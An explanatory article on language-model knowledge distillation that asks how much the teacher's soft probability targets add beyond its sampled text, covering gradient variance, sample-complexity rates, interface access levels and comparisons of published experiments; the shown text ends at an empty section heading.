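# How much soft logit targets add to language model distillation beyond sampled text

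## What a student model can learn from

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Engineers mostly use it to get a small, cheap model that behaves like a large, expensive one. When both are language models, the student can learn from the text the teacher writes in response to prompts, or from the probabilities the teacher computes for every possible next word before writing one. Anyone who can use the teacher can collect its text, but outsiders get only the probabilities that the operator's interface returns. How much the probabilities add beyond the text therefore matters to developers who shrink their own models and to companies that worry about a rival copying theirs through a paid interface.

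The word "distillation" covers both kinds of training, which can be confusing. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages of language model training, distinguishes two senses of the word. Colloquially, it means any use of a stronger model's outputs to train a smaller model. In the older, technical sense, it means training the smaller model to match the teacher's probabilities.

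### Tokens, probabilities and losses

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. Take the unfinished sentence "The cat sat on the" and a toy vocabulary of four tokens (real ones run to tens of thousands or more). The model reads the sentence so far and gives each token a raw score, its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities, by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

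P(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_w exp(z_w)

Suppose the teacher's logits are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and that a half-trained student has its own, flatter opinion:

| Token | mat | sofa | roof | moon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's logit | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Teacher's probability, P | 0.644 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.032 |
| Teacher's log-probability | −0.44 | −1.44 | −2.44 | −3.44 |
| Student's probability, Q | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

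Interfaces usually report these numbers as log-probabilities, which are the natural logarithms of the probabilities. In the table, each log-probability equals the logit minus 3.44. Subtracting the same constant from every logit does not change the softmax, so a full list of log-probabilities is as good as the logits for training a student to match the teacher's distribution.

To write the next token, the model draws one from the distribution. It draws "mat" about 64 times in 100 and "moon" about 3 times. It then adds the token to the sentence and starts again. A reader sees only the token drawn at each position.

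Training needs a loss, a number that falls as the student gets closer to its target. If all the student sees is that the teacher wrote "mat", the loss is −log Q(mat), or 0.92. Had the teacher happened to write "moon", it would have been 2.30. This is the cross-entropy against a "one-hot" target, a distribution with all its weight on one token, and ordinary pretraining applies the same formula to human text. If the student sees the teacher's whole distribution, the loss is the cross-entropy against soft targets:

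−Σ_v P(v) log Q(v) = 1.09

That is the average of the four single-token losses, weighted by how often the teacher would write each token. The sampled-token loss, averaged over enough draws, therefore also comes to 1.09. *KDRL* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models, proves the matching result for whole answers, which is that fine-tuning on text drawn from the teacher minimises the same divergence as matching the teacher's distribution over answers. Both targets train toward the same student, but sampled tokens give a noisier training signal.

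The divergence in question is the forward KL (for Kullback–Leibler), and it is what remains of the cross-entropy after subtracting the teacher's own entropy, which training cannot change. In the example the entropy is 0.95 and the forward KL 0.14. Reverse KL swaps the roles:

Forward KL = Σ_v P(v) log [P(v) / Q(v)]

Reverse KL = Σ_v Q(v) log [Q(v) / P(v)]

For the two distributions in the table, the reverse KL is 0.16, so the choice of direction makes little difference there. It matters more when the student leaves something out. If the student's probability for "moon" drops to 0.0001, the "moon" term of the forward KL is about 0.19, more than the entire divergence before, while the same term of the reverse KL is practically zero. Forward KL penalizes a student for missing anything the teacher might have written, while reverse KL penalizes it for writing what the teacher would not and lets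 it drop the teacher's rarer options. *MiniLLM* (2023), which made the case for reverse KL in text generation, argues that a small student trained with forward KL ends up spreading probability over text the teacher would never produce. The two directions are sure to agree only if the student has enough capacity and training finds the exact optimum. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) says these conditions rarely hold for language models.

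### Where the two methods come from

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the probability-based method its name. It describes how to compress large image and speech classifiers, or ensembles of them, into single small networks, and credits the basic idea to earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. Hinton and colleagues argue that the relative probabilities a classifier gives to wrong answers contain information about how it generalises, which the correct label alone lacks. For example, a classifier shown a picture of a BMW gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot".

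From this they drew two claims about soft targets: each training example holds much more information, and the gradient, which determines how training adjusts the student, varies much less from example to example. The small vocabulary above illustrates the second claim. For each token, the gradient with respect to the student's logit is the student's probability minus the target. With the teacher's distribution as target, the gradient is −0.24 for "mat", +0.06 for "sofa", +0.11 for "roof" and +0.07 for "moon". Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the logit for "mat" and lowers the others, "roof" most and "sofa" least. If the target is a single drawn "mat", the values are −0.60, +0.30, +0.20 and +0.10, and "sofa" is lowered most even though it is the teacher's second choice. When the teacher occasionally draws "moon", the update lowers "mat" too. Individual updates can therefore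 go in the wrong direction, although the errors cancel over many draws.

Hinton and colleagues made both claims only for soft targets with high entropy, where the teacher spreads its probability over several options. A low-entropy example is the prompt "The capital of France is", which *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses to explain text generation. A good teacher puts nearly all its probability on "Paris", so the full distribution and a token sampled from it are almost the same target.

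Hinton and colleagues dealt with overconfident teachers by dividing every logit by a temperature T above 1 before the softmax, which flattens the distribution. At T = 2, the teacher's probabilities for the four tokens become 0.455, 0.276, 0.167 and 0.102, so unlikely tokens weigh more in the loss. The student is trained at the same temperature but used at T = 1. At very high temperatures, this amounts to minimizing the squared difference between the student's and teacher's logits, as Caruana's group had done. Where correct labels existed, Hinton and colleagues also added the ordinary loss on those labels, usually with a much lower weight.

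A language model gives a long sequence of answers, each depending on the earlier ones, whereas a classifier gives one answer per input. A language model can therefore be distilled in more than one way, and Kim and Rush (2016) were the first to spell out the options, for machine translation, in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*. Their "word-level" method, now called token-level distillation because current models predict tokens, applies the soft-target loss at every position of a sentence and adds up the results. It needs text to run on, because the teacher's distribution at each position depends on the words so far. Fang and colleagues note that this text may come from the original dataset or from the teacher.

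Their other method, sequence-level distillation, takes as its target the teacher's distribution over complete translations. For a source sentence x and a translation y the loss is

−Σ_y P(y | x) log Q(y | x)

and the sum runs over every possible translation, a number that grows exponentially with length. Kim and Rush replaced the whole sum with one translation. They let the teacher produce a high-scoring output by beam search, a procedure that keeps the few best partial sentences at each step, and trained the student on that output as if it were ordinary data. They conceded that this looks like a poor approximation (a single output held only around 1 to 2 percent of the teacher's probability) but found that it worked. What is left of the method is plain fine-tuning on the teacher's text, with no probabilities anywhere. Translation researchers also call it "hard" distillation and the token-level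 kind "soft", as the survey *KD4MT* (2026) records.

Beam search returns something close to the teacher's most probable output rather than a random sample, so a student trained on beam-search outputs learns a sharper distribution than the teacher's. Kim and Rush mention random sampling as an alternative. The average loss on the text equals the soft-target loss only when the text is randomly sampled from the teacher.

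Sampled text works for any pair of models, but Lambert points out that soft targets usually require the teacher and student to share a vocabulary, because the probabilities have to line up token by token.

### Five levels of access

Researchers often divide distillation methods into black-box and white-box. In *KDFP*, Swift and Psounis (2026) call methods black-box if they use only the teacher's inputs and outputs, and white-box if they use the model's internals. This division is too coarse for judging interfaces, since many can return some probabilities without giving access to the model itself. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), a study of how much training data leaks through such interfaces, treats access as a scale, where the operator shows probabilities for the top m tokens and m ranges from zero to the whole vocabulary. For distillation, it helps to distinguish five levels of access.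 In the table, the teacher has just written "mat", except in the last row, where the user has supplied "roof".

| Level of access | What the user receives at this position |
|---|---|
| Text only | mat |
| Log-probability of each sampled token | mat, −0.44 |
| Top k log-probabilities (here k = 2) | mat, −0.44; sofa, −1.44 |
| Full distribution | all four log-probabilities |
| Scoring of supplied text | roof, −2.44 |

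With one probability per token, the user learns that the teacher gave "mat" 0.644 and that the other three tokens share the remaining 0.356, but not in what proportions. With the top two visible, the unseen remainder, or tail mass, shrinks to 0.119. A student can train on the visible probabilities by rescaling them to add up to one, which here gives targets of 0.73 and 0.27. *A Little Help Goes a Long Way* (Rawat, Sadhanala and colleagues, 2024) defines top-k distillation this way. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) documents an interface that returned each output token's log-probability along with a handful of the most likely alternatives.

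Scoring access lets the user choose the text, whereas the other levels concern text that the teacher wrote. A scoring interface might also return one number per token or many, so this access is not simply one step up from the full distribution. Even one number per token makes a new kind of training possible. Suppose the student writes "roof", to which it gave a log-probability of −1.61, and the teacher gives the same token −2.44. The teacher's score minus the student's is −0.83, which means the student gives "roof" a higher probability than the teacher does. Lambert describes implementations that use this difference as the training signal. Averaged over the student's own draws, it equals the reverse KL with its sign flipped. A student can reduce the forward KL by training on the teacher's text alone, but this way of reducing the reverse KL needs the teacher's scores on the student's text.

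### Three comparisons that look alike

When a paper reports that distillation with probabilities beat some alternative, it matters a great deal what the alternative was.

The cleanest test trains two students from the same checkpoint, on the same teacher-written answers, for equally long. At each position, one student learns to predict the token the teacher wrote, and the other learns to match the teacher's distribution. Only the target differs, so the gap between the students measures what soft targets add. The size of that gap still depends on how the teacher's text was decoded. If the teacher always wrote its most likely token, the student on text would learn "mat" with probability 1 and the student on soft targets would learn it with probability 0.644, so the gap would partly reflect two different goals.

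A second design trains both students on the same human-written corpus. One student learns to predict the next token in the corpus, and the other learns to match the teacher's distribution at the same position, often blended with the corpus token. Rawat and colleagues set up their pretraining losses this way, and Hinton and colleagues used a similar design with labelled images. Because only one student learns from the teacher, better performance by that student shows that the teacher helped. It doesn't show whether the teacher's text would have helped as much, which a company deciding whether to hide its model's probabilities would want to know.

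The remaining comparison is between fine-tuning on the teacher's text and on-policy distillation, in which the student generates text and the teacher scores it. The two methods differ in at least two ways. On-policy distillation replaces the single-token target with a score or distribution, and it uses the student's own text, including its mistakes, instead of the teacher's. It often also replaces forward KL with reverse KL as the loss. If the on-policy student performs better, any of these differences could be the reason.

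Well-known papers make several of these comparisons at once. The opening chart in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) shows two methods that train on reference answers from the dataset, one that trains on the teacher's outputs and one that trains on the student's, so no two methods in it share the teacher's text. In Kim and Rush's main comparison, the word-level student trained on human translations and the sequence-level student on the teacher's, so the two differed in training text as well as in the kind of target. Their experiments also include a comparison that isolates soft targets but gets less attention, between sequence-level distillation alone and the same teacher translations with the word-level loss added.

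## What theory says about learning from samples and from probabilities

If the teacher writes its text at temperature 1, a student that sees only the text and a student that sees every probability receive the same training signal on average. The proof is short. The gradient for each of the student's logits is the student's probability minus the target, so if the teacher wrote token y, the sampled-token gradient for any token v is

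Q(v) − 1[y = v]

where the bracketed term is 1 if y is v and 0 otherwise. The teacher writes v with probability P(v), so that term averages P(v), and the gradient averages

Q(v) − P(v)

which is the gradient of the soft-target loss. The student's weights affect its logits in the same way under either loss, so the average gradients agree for every weight in the network too. Summing over the positions of teacher-written text extends the result to complete answers.

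Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) reach the same result from the full forward KL in *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability*. They replace the sum over the vocabulary with a single term, log P(y) − log Q(y), which has the same average when y is sampled from the teacher. They then drop log P(y), because training cannot change it. The remaining term does not contain the teacher's probability, so a student trained on text alone still gets a gradient that is correct on average.

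Training on sampled text and training on the teacher's probabilities have the same optimum, even when the student is too small to match the teacher. Soft targets therefore don't remove the side effects of forward KL. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, prove that a student at an optimum of this loss has a higher average entropy than its teacher, by exactly the divergence that remains between them. If the student can't match its teacher, its predictions are therefore less certain on average, whether it learned from text or from probabilities.

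The equality applies to raw gradients. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) points out that it does not carry through gradient clipping or optimizer updates, which are nonlinear in the gradient. Language model training normally uses both, so two real students could end up slightly different even if the noise averaged out perfectly.

### When the averages stop matching

The derivation holds only if each token is a fresh draw from the distribution the student should learn. Several common ways of collecting text violate this condition.

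Changing the sampling temperature is the mildest case. At T = 0.5, the teacher in the "mat" example writes "mat" with probability 0.865 instead of 0.644, and a student trained on that text learns the sharper distribution. Anyone who has the teacher's probabilities can correct for this. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which weights each token by its true probability divided by the probability with which the sampler picked it. Someone with only the text cannot compute that ratio. If they know the temperature, however, they can approximately undo the sharpening by running the student at T = 2, because the student will have learned logits twice as large as the teacher's.

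Cutting off unlikely tokens before sampling does more damage. Anshumann and colleagues note that the estimate becomes biased if the sampler gives zero probability to a token that has nonzero probability under the teacher, because reweighting can't correct for a token that is never sampled. Greedy decoding, which always picks the teacher's most likely token, is the extreme case.

Filtering is harder to classify, because people do it on purpose. Suppose a developer keeps only the answers that reach a correct result, and half the answers that begin with "mat" fail the check while all the others pass. Then only about 47 percent of the remaining answers begin with "mat", and a student trained on them learns the teacher's distribution given that the answer passes. That distribution may well be a better target than the teacher's own. But a student trained on soft targets at the same positions would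 still learn the teacher's original probability for "mat", 0.644, so the gap between the two students would no longer be due to noise alone.

Repeating sampled data also creates a risk of memorisation. Long contexts rarely occur twice in a dataset, so each one usually comes with a single sampled token. Each further pass trains the student on that same token, and a large enough student can lower its loss by memorising it. A soft target gives the student the teacher's actual distribution at that position on every pass.

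Reverse KL requires the teacher's scores on text that the student generates. *Dr. OPD* (2026) derives the reverse KL gradient as an average over the student's generated tokens, each weighted by the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities. The choice between forward and reverse KL may matter less for a capable student, because Zucchet and Linderman show that the two gradients are nearly the same once the student is close to its teacher.

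### How noisy a single token is

The size of the noise is easy to work out. At one position, the sampled gradient for token v differs from its average only through the term that is 1 with probability P(v) and 0 otherwise. Such a term has variance P(v)[1 − P(v)]. Adding these up over the vocabulary gives the total variance of the gradient with respect to the logits:

Σ_v P(v) [1 − P(v)] = 1 − Σ_v P(v)²

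This is also the chance that two independent draws from the teacher would differ. The student's distribution does not appear in it at all.

If a teacher assigns probabilities (0.5, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10) to the next token, their squares add up to 0.345 and the variance of a sampled target is 0.655. For (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), the squares add up to 0.941 and the variance is about 0.059, roughly eleven times smaller. Soft targets have zero variance in both cases, so they help most where the teacher spreads probability over several tokens. They help little where it puts nearly all the probability on one token, as it often does when finishing a word or copying a name it has already written.

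The noise also matters more as training goes on. With the teacher and half-trained student from the "mat" example, the average gradient has a squared length of 0.081, while the variance of a single draw is 0.52. Averaging six or seven draws brings the variance down to the squared length of the gradient. Once the student has closed half the gap at every token, that squared length is a quarter as large, and matching it takes about 26 draws. The student therefore needs much more text to learn whether the probability of "sofa" is 0.20 or 0.24 than to learn that "mat" is likely.

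More draws can substitute for soft targets. Averaging k draws at a position divides the variance by k, and *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) proves that in linear regression the variance of the student's predictions falls at the same 1/k rate when it trains on the average of k teacher responses. Anshumann and colleagues tested a similar approach in language model pretraining, training a 300-million-parameter student on web text and replacing a 3-billion-parameter teacher's full distribution at each position with tokens drawn at random from it. With an average of 2.4 distinct tokens per position, the student reached a loss of 2.77, compared with 2.75 with the full distribution and 2.81 for a student trained on the web text alone. An average of five distinct tokens matched the full distribution. The experiment didn't test a single teacher draw, since the 2.81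 student learned from the actual next token in the web text, but it suggests that a handful of draws removes most of the harmful noise.

Someone who buys text from an interface does not normally get several draws at the same position, because two answers to one prompt soon diverge and their later positions no longer share a context. But training averages over many positions, and where similar contexts require similar updates, their noise partly cancels. Extra text can therefore partly substitute for extra draws at the same position.

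Soft targets don't remove all gradient noise, because each batch contains different contexts and the average gradient differs between them. By the law of total variance, the overall variance is the average variance within contexts plus the variance between them, and soft targets remove only the variance within contexts. If the student matches its teacher exactly, though, the soft-target gradient is zero in every context, so neither kind of noise remains. With sampled tokens, noise keeps moving the student around its optimum unless the learning rate shrinks.

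Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, prove a version of this beyond a single position. They study generalized linear models, such as logistic regression, in which the student gets only some of the teacher's input features. Training on labels and training on the teacher's predictions lead to the same solution, but the distilled student's weights scatter less around it when averaged over the course of training. The difference grows with the variance of the labels.

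They then looked for the same pattern in language models. They sorted web text by how uncertain a GPT-2 medium model was about its tokens, and trained GPT-2 small students on each portion, with and without a GPT-2 medium teacher. The distilled students reached a given validation loss in fewer steps on every portion, with the largest reduction on the most uncertain text. This fits the variance argument, but the students without a teacher learned only from the web text, so some of the reduction could come from the teacher's knowledge.

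### Zhao and Zhu's three rates

The variance calculation measures how noisy one update is. Zhao and Zhu (2023), in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, work out how much data a student needs in a deliberately simple model of distillation. There are S possible inputs and A possible labels, and the teacher is a table that gives the probability of every label for every input. The student receives n samples, each consisting of an input drawn from a fixed distribution and a label drawn from the teacher's probabilities for that input. The student has no prior knowledge and can represent any table. For a language model, an input would be the text so far and a label the next token. Zhao and Zhu show that their results also hold in this case, even though positions in the same text are not independent.

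They measure error by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities, averaged over inputs. For a single input, this equals the largest difference between the two models' probabilities for any set of tokens. In the "mat" example it is 0.244, which is the difference in the probability of "mat" alone.

The student may receive the sampled label alone (a "hard label"), the label with the teacher's probability for it, or the teacher's full distribution for that input. In 2023 Zhao and Zhu matched each of these to an OpenAI model. GPT-4's interface returned only text, an early GPT-3 interface also returned the log-likelihood of each generated token, and anyone could download GPT-2 and read every logit.

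For each kind of access, they prove how fast the best possible student's error falls in the worst case, up to constants and logarithmic factors. The last column of the table applies these rates to 1,000 inputs and 100 labels, leaving out those factors.

| What the student sees with each input | Worst-case error | Samples for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled label | √(SA/n) | 1 billion |
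| Sampled label and its probability | SA/n | 10 million |
| Full distribution | S/n | 100,000 |

With hard labels, the student can do no better than estimate probabilities by counting. If "mat" follows an input in 60 cases out of 100, the student estimates its probability as 0.60. The error in such estimates shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as much data. If the student also receives the probability of each sampled label, it learns the exact probability of "mat" after that input from a single appearance, and the only remaining error comes from labels that have not yet appeared. With full distributions, one appearance of an input gives the probability of every label for that input. Error then comes only from inputs missing from the training data, and the rate at which it shrinks does not depend on the number of labels.

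The table compares worst cases, and a different teacher is the worst case in each row. Hard labels do worst on a teacher whose probabilities are almost uniform, with differences too small to detect from n samples. For a student that also sees the sampled label's probability, the hardest teacher puts most of its weight on one label and spreads the rest over labels too rare to appear in the sample. With full distributions, the difficulty comes only from rare inputs, regardless of the teacher's probabilities. Zhao and Zhu conjecture that no single teacher brings out all three limits at once. The factor of 10,000 between the top and bottom rows is therefore not a prediction for any particular model.

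#### Why the obvious loss fails

A student that sees the probability of each sampled token still has to use it properly. The natural idea is to weight each token's loss by the teacher's probability, as the soft-target loss does:

−Σ_i P(y_i) log Q(y_i)

This counts the probability twice, because likely tokens already appear more often in the sample and the weight multiplies their influence again. Zhao and Zhu prove that the student converges to the teacher's squared probabilities, rescaled to add up to one. For the "mat" example these are 0.865, 0.117, 0.016 and 0.002, the same distribution that sampling at T = 0.5 produces. Its total variation distance from the true distribution is 0.221, and more data will not reduce it. The mistake is harmless only if the teacher is completely certain or completely undecided, because squaring and rescaling leaves those distributions unchanged.

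The proposed remedy is to penalise the squared difference between the student's and teacher's log-probabilities for the sampled token. The student then copies the teacher's log-probability for every label it has seen. In a simulation with 100 inputs and 25 labels, the error of the student trained with the naive loss levelled off, while the other students' errors kept falling. An interface that returns one log-probability per token may therefore help a good deal if the student is trained with a suitable loss, but with the naive loss the student could do worse than if it were trained on the text alone.

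#### Why a confident teacher narrows the gap

The square-root rate for hard labels is a worst case, and Zhao and Zhu also give a bound that depends on the teacher. Let ξ be twice the total probability that the teacher assigns to labels other than its most likely one, taken at the input where this probability is largest. The bound multiplies the square-root term by √ξ and adds S/n. If the teacher assigns its most likely label a probability of at least 0.97 on every input, ξ is at most 0.06 and the square-root term shrinks to about a quarter. As ξ approaches zero, hard labels get the same S/n rate as full distributions, because when only one label is possible for an input, a single sample gives the same information as the full distribution.

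This bound suits real text poorly because ξ is set by the least certain input, so a single open-ended context is enough to make it uninformative. Text often mixes nearly certain tokens with tokens that have many plausible alternatives. The variance formula averages over positions, so it is probably the better guide for real text.

### Other accounts of why soft targets help

Most theory of distillation makes a different comparison, between hard labels from real-world data and soft labels from a teacher. In *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021) begin with an ideal teacher that outputs the true probability of every class. Its probabilities and the observed labels both give unbiased estimates of the student's true error, but the estimate from probabilities has lower variance. They tested this by training a logistic regression student on artificial data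 with known true probabilities. Soft labels gave clearly better accuracy when there were few training examples, and the advantage shrank as the number of examples grew.

Real teachers get the probabilities wrong, which adds bias. Menon and colleagues bound the error of the student's training objective by the sum of two terms. The first is a variance term that falls with the number of examples, and the second depends on the distance between the teacher's probabilities and the true ones, which more examples do not reduce. The most accurate teacher therefore may not produce the best student. They trained image classifiers of increasing depth on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, and distilled each into the same small network. The teacher's accuracy kept rising with depth, but its probabilities got worse beyond 14 layers, and the 14-layer teacher produced the best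 student.

Dao, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference*, distinguish two problems with a teacher's probabilities. If the teacher underfits, its probabilities are wrong and the student inherits the error. If it overfits, it may do well on new examples but still give misleading probabilities on its own training examples, which are often the ones the student learns from. Dao and colleagues counter overfitting by having the teacher label only examples it did not train on, and underfitting by using the true labels to correct the loss. On CIFAR-10, an image dataset with ten classes, these changes raised student accuracy by up to 1.5 percent when the teacher overfitted.

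*Knowledge Distillation Performs Partial Variance Reduction* (2023) finds the same trade-off in the training updates. Distillation makes the updates less noisy, but an imperfect teacher can also shift the average update away from the one the true labels would give.

When the goal is to copy a language model, bias is mostly the same whether the student trains on the teacher's text or its probabilities. Both contain the teacher's mistakes, so the student learns the same errors from either, and only the variance differs. The bias-variance accounts do explain why distilling from a strong teacher can beat training on raw data, but a student can also get that benefit from the teacher's text.

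It is unclear how much of the student's improvement lower variance explains. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) argues that the variance result follows directly from a textbook identity and does not explain why the student should become more accurate. Menon and colleagues do give a bound in which lower variance means a smaller gap between training error and true error. But it is an upper bound, and they concede that their bounds on imperfect teachers may be loose, so the objection has some force.

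A more popular explanation, from Hinton and colleagues, is that a teacher's probabilities for wrong answers show which classes resemble each other. Zhao and Zhu cite a 2020 paper by Müller, Kornblith and Hinton as evidence that this is not the whole explanation, since distillation also works with only two classes, where there is just one wrong answer. The argument for soft targets is also weaker when the alternative is sampled text. A photograph of a BMW carries the label "BMW" however often it appears in the training set, so hard labels never reveal any resemblance to a garbage truck. But a language model that gives "sofa" a probability of 0.237 will write "sofa" in about a quarter of its answers, so a student can learn the resemblance from enough sampled text.

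Another proposal is that soft targets act like label smoothing, which moves a little of each hard label's probability evenly onto the other classes to discourage overconfidence. Menon and colleagues treat smoothing as a trade-off that makes the target slightly wrong but less variable. Later work, summarised by Fang and colleagues, describes distillation as an adaptive form of smoothing, in which the amount depends on the example. For language models, spreading probability evenly does not seem to be what helps. When Anshumann and colleagues kept the teacher's 50 most probable tokens and spread the leftover probability evenly over the vocabulary, the student's loss was 2.85, worse than the 2.81 it reached with no teacher. Most tokens make no sense in most contexts, so it matters a great deal which tokens get the leftover probability.

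### From tables to language models

Zhao and Zhu's student learns each row of its table separately, so seeing how the teacher continues "The cat sat on the" doesn't help it predict what follows "The dog sat on the". A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 contexts of just ten tokens, and even if only a tiny fraction are plausible, no dataset comes near covering them. If the S/n rate applied to language models, even a student trained on full distributions would learn almost nothing about new text. Language models do better because they share weights across contexts, so what they learn from one sentence changes their predictions for others.

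Sharing helps a student trained on sampled text, since draws from similar contexts can stand in for repeated draws from one. Soft targets benefit from sharing too, so it does not necessarily close the gap. Dao and colleagues cite a result by Phuong and Lampert (2019) for linear classifiers, where a student can learn its teacher perfectly once it has more training examples than input dimensions. Each soft label gives one linear equation in the teacher's weights, and enough equations determine the weights and therefore the teacher's behaviour on unseen inputs. Labels sampled from the same teacher would leave some error at any finite sample size. For models whose logits are linear in d features, Zhao and Zhu conjecture that the number of features replaces the huge number of contexts in the error rates, but that the square root remains for hard labels. The error in the student's weights would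 fall no faster than √(d/n) with hard labels, and no faster than d/n with the sampled label's probability added.

Both of these assume a student that could match its teacher, but distilled language models are usually too small for that. Zucchet and Linderman built a toy model of this case, in which the student predicts tokens from a 64-token vocabulary using one set of weights for all contexts. The student nearly reproduces the teacher when there are few contexts, but when there are too many it cannot fit them all, however long it trains. Cleaner targets would help such a student reach its best possible fit sooner, without improving that fit. A small student might therefore gain less from soft targets in the long run than the rates suggest, because its capacity would limit it before the amount of data did.

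Pretraining has an effect in the same direction, and Zhao and Zhu list it among the factors their bounds leave out. A real student usually already has most of its knowledge of language and needs the teacher only for what it lacks. Pretraining doesn't reduce the noise in each sampled token, which depends only on the teacher, but it leaves the student less to learn from those noisy samples. How much less depends on the student and the task, and existing theory can't quantify it.

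Total variation may also be a stricter error measure than an imitator needs, because it counts all misplaced probability, while people who copy a model usually want its abilities. A student that gives "mat" a probability of 0.40 instead of 0.644 has an error of 0.244, yet under greedy decoding it writes the same word as its teacher. Zhao and Zhu's rates give the number of samples needed to reproduce a distribution, and reproducing the teacher's abilities may take far fewer.

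## Experiments that add soft targets to the same training text

The teacher's probabilities tend to add little to students' scores on capability tests. In eight comparisons from 2026, two students learned from the same text, and one also saw the probabilities. That student scored between 1.1 points lower and 2.8 points higher than the other in seven comparisons, and 6.8 points higher in the eighth. None of these experiments measured how much extra text would have closed the gap. The one study that plotted scores against the amount of data for both kinds of target changed too many other things to show this.

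### Translation and early instruction-following work

Kim and Rush compressed recurrent translation models and scored them with BLEU, which counts the words and phrases a translation shares with a human one. Their English-to-German experiment used 4 million sentence pairs, a teacher with four layers of 1,000 units, and students with two layers of 500 or 300 units. The student trained on the teacher's translations scored higher than the student trained on the teacher's word probabilities. Their Thai-to-English experiment used only 90,000 pairs, a teacher with two layers of 500 units, and a student with two layers of 100 units. The two training methods scored about equally well there.

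However, the word-level student trained on human translations, while the teacher's translations had the advantage of beam search, which compares several continuations before choosing one. The teacher's next-word probabilities on a human translation don't contain the result of that search. Kim and Rush's best student beat an undistilled one by 4.2 BLEU when both picked the most likely word at each step, but by only 1.7 when both used beam search. This suggests that much of what the student learned was how to translate well without beam search.

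The best-known papers on instruction following, *MiniLLM* and Agarwal and colleagues' paper, mainly argue for particular losses and for training on the student's own text, so they are less useful for judging what probabilities add. Later researchers ran the same losses on fixed text, and their results (below) are a better guide.

Raman, Mani and colleagues (2023) came closer to isolating the effect of soft targets in *For Distillation, Tokens Are Not All You Need*. Their method, SLIM, trains on text sampled from the teacher together with the largest 5 percent of the teacher's logits at each step, and works with teachers of around 70 billion parameters. They report that it beat supervised fine-tuning on a wide range of language tasks. But SLIM also weights the soft loss against the ordinary loss according to how confident the student and teacher are, and it beat standard distillation too,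 which already uses the teacher's probabilities. So at least part of its lead over fine-tuning probably comes from the weighting.

### Six pairs of models

In *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026) compared training with and without soft targets on the same text, using several pairs of models. Each teacher answered about 66,000 prompts on general reasoning, 50,000 on mathematics or 157,000 on Python programming. One student learned to predict the teacher's tokens, while the other minimised the forward KL to the teacher's full distribution at the same positions. Both trained with LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. The tests score correct answers rather than similarity to the teacher.

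| Teacher → student (B = billion parameters) | Tests | Text only | Soft targets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B → Llama 3.2 1B | General reasoning | 16.4 | 23.2 | +6.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B → 3B | General reasoning | 51.0 | 52.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B → 3B | General reasoning | 52.5 | 51.9 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B → 1.5B | Mathematics | 52.4 | 53.5 | +1.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B → 1.3B | Python | 44.7 | 46.8 | +2.1 |
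| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B → 1.5B | Python | 54.2 | 53.1 | −1.1 |

The Llama result stands out, but some of the scores behind it are below chance. Two of its four tests, MMLU and ARC-Challenge, are multiple-choice exams with four options per question, so guessing should score about 25 percent. The text-only student scored 22.5 percent on MMLU and 24.0 percent on ARC-Challenge, up from 19.8 and 21.6 before distillation. A model can score below chance if it often fails to put its answer in the required format, because the automatic grader then marks it wrong. The soft-target student scored about 33 percent on both tests. The probabilities clearly helped this student, and its lead over the text-only student is much larger than the spread of 1 to 3 points across seeds on the tests that account for most of it. But some of the help may have been in learning to give an answer that could be graded. Neither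 student came close to the teacher, which averaged 57.6 across the four tests.

The Qwen2.5 3B student started out much stronger, averaging 44.4 before distillation. Training on a 7B teacher's text closed 37 percent of the gap to the teacher, and training on its probabilities closed 34 percent. Training on text did better on three of the four tests.

With the 32B teacher, soft targets have the higher average only because of BBH, a set of hard multi-step reasoning tasks, where the soft-target student scored 44.0 and the text-only student 34.4. The text-only student was slightly ahead on the other three tests. Oddly, the text-only student did much better on BBH with the 7B teacher, scoring 41.5. Perhaps a much stronger teacher's text is harder for a small student to learn from, and the probabilities make up for some of that. The sizes in the table loosely fit this idea, since soft targets helped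 in both pairs where the teacher was at least eight times larger and did not help in the pair closest in size. But the two coding pairs had opposite results despite having nearly the same size ratio.

The differences in mathematics scores are within the noise. On GSM8K, which contains school word problems, the text-only student scored 65.8 with a spread of 4.4 across seeds, and the soft-target student scored 68.7 with a spread of 0.9. On MATH, which contains competition problems, the text-only student scored half a point higher. Wang and colleagues list their five seeds under evaluation, so the spreads probably reflect variation between evaluation runs. Retraining the students might add more variation.

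The programming students always chose their most likely token, so their outputs had no randomness to average over. DeepSeek-Coder's 3-point lead on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, is a difference of five problems. On a version of the same problems with stricter checks, the lead shrinks to one problem.

Wang and colleagues used one learning rate for each pair of models, whichever target the student learned from. Sampled tokens give a noisier gradient, so they may well work best with a lower learning rate or a larger batch size. If so, the table slightly understates how well training on sampled text works.

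### A model that teaches itself

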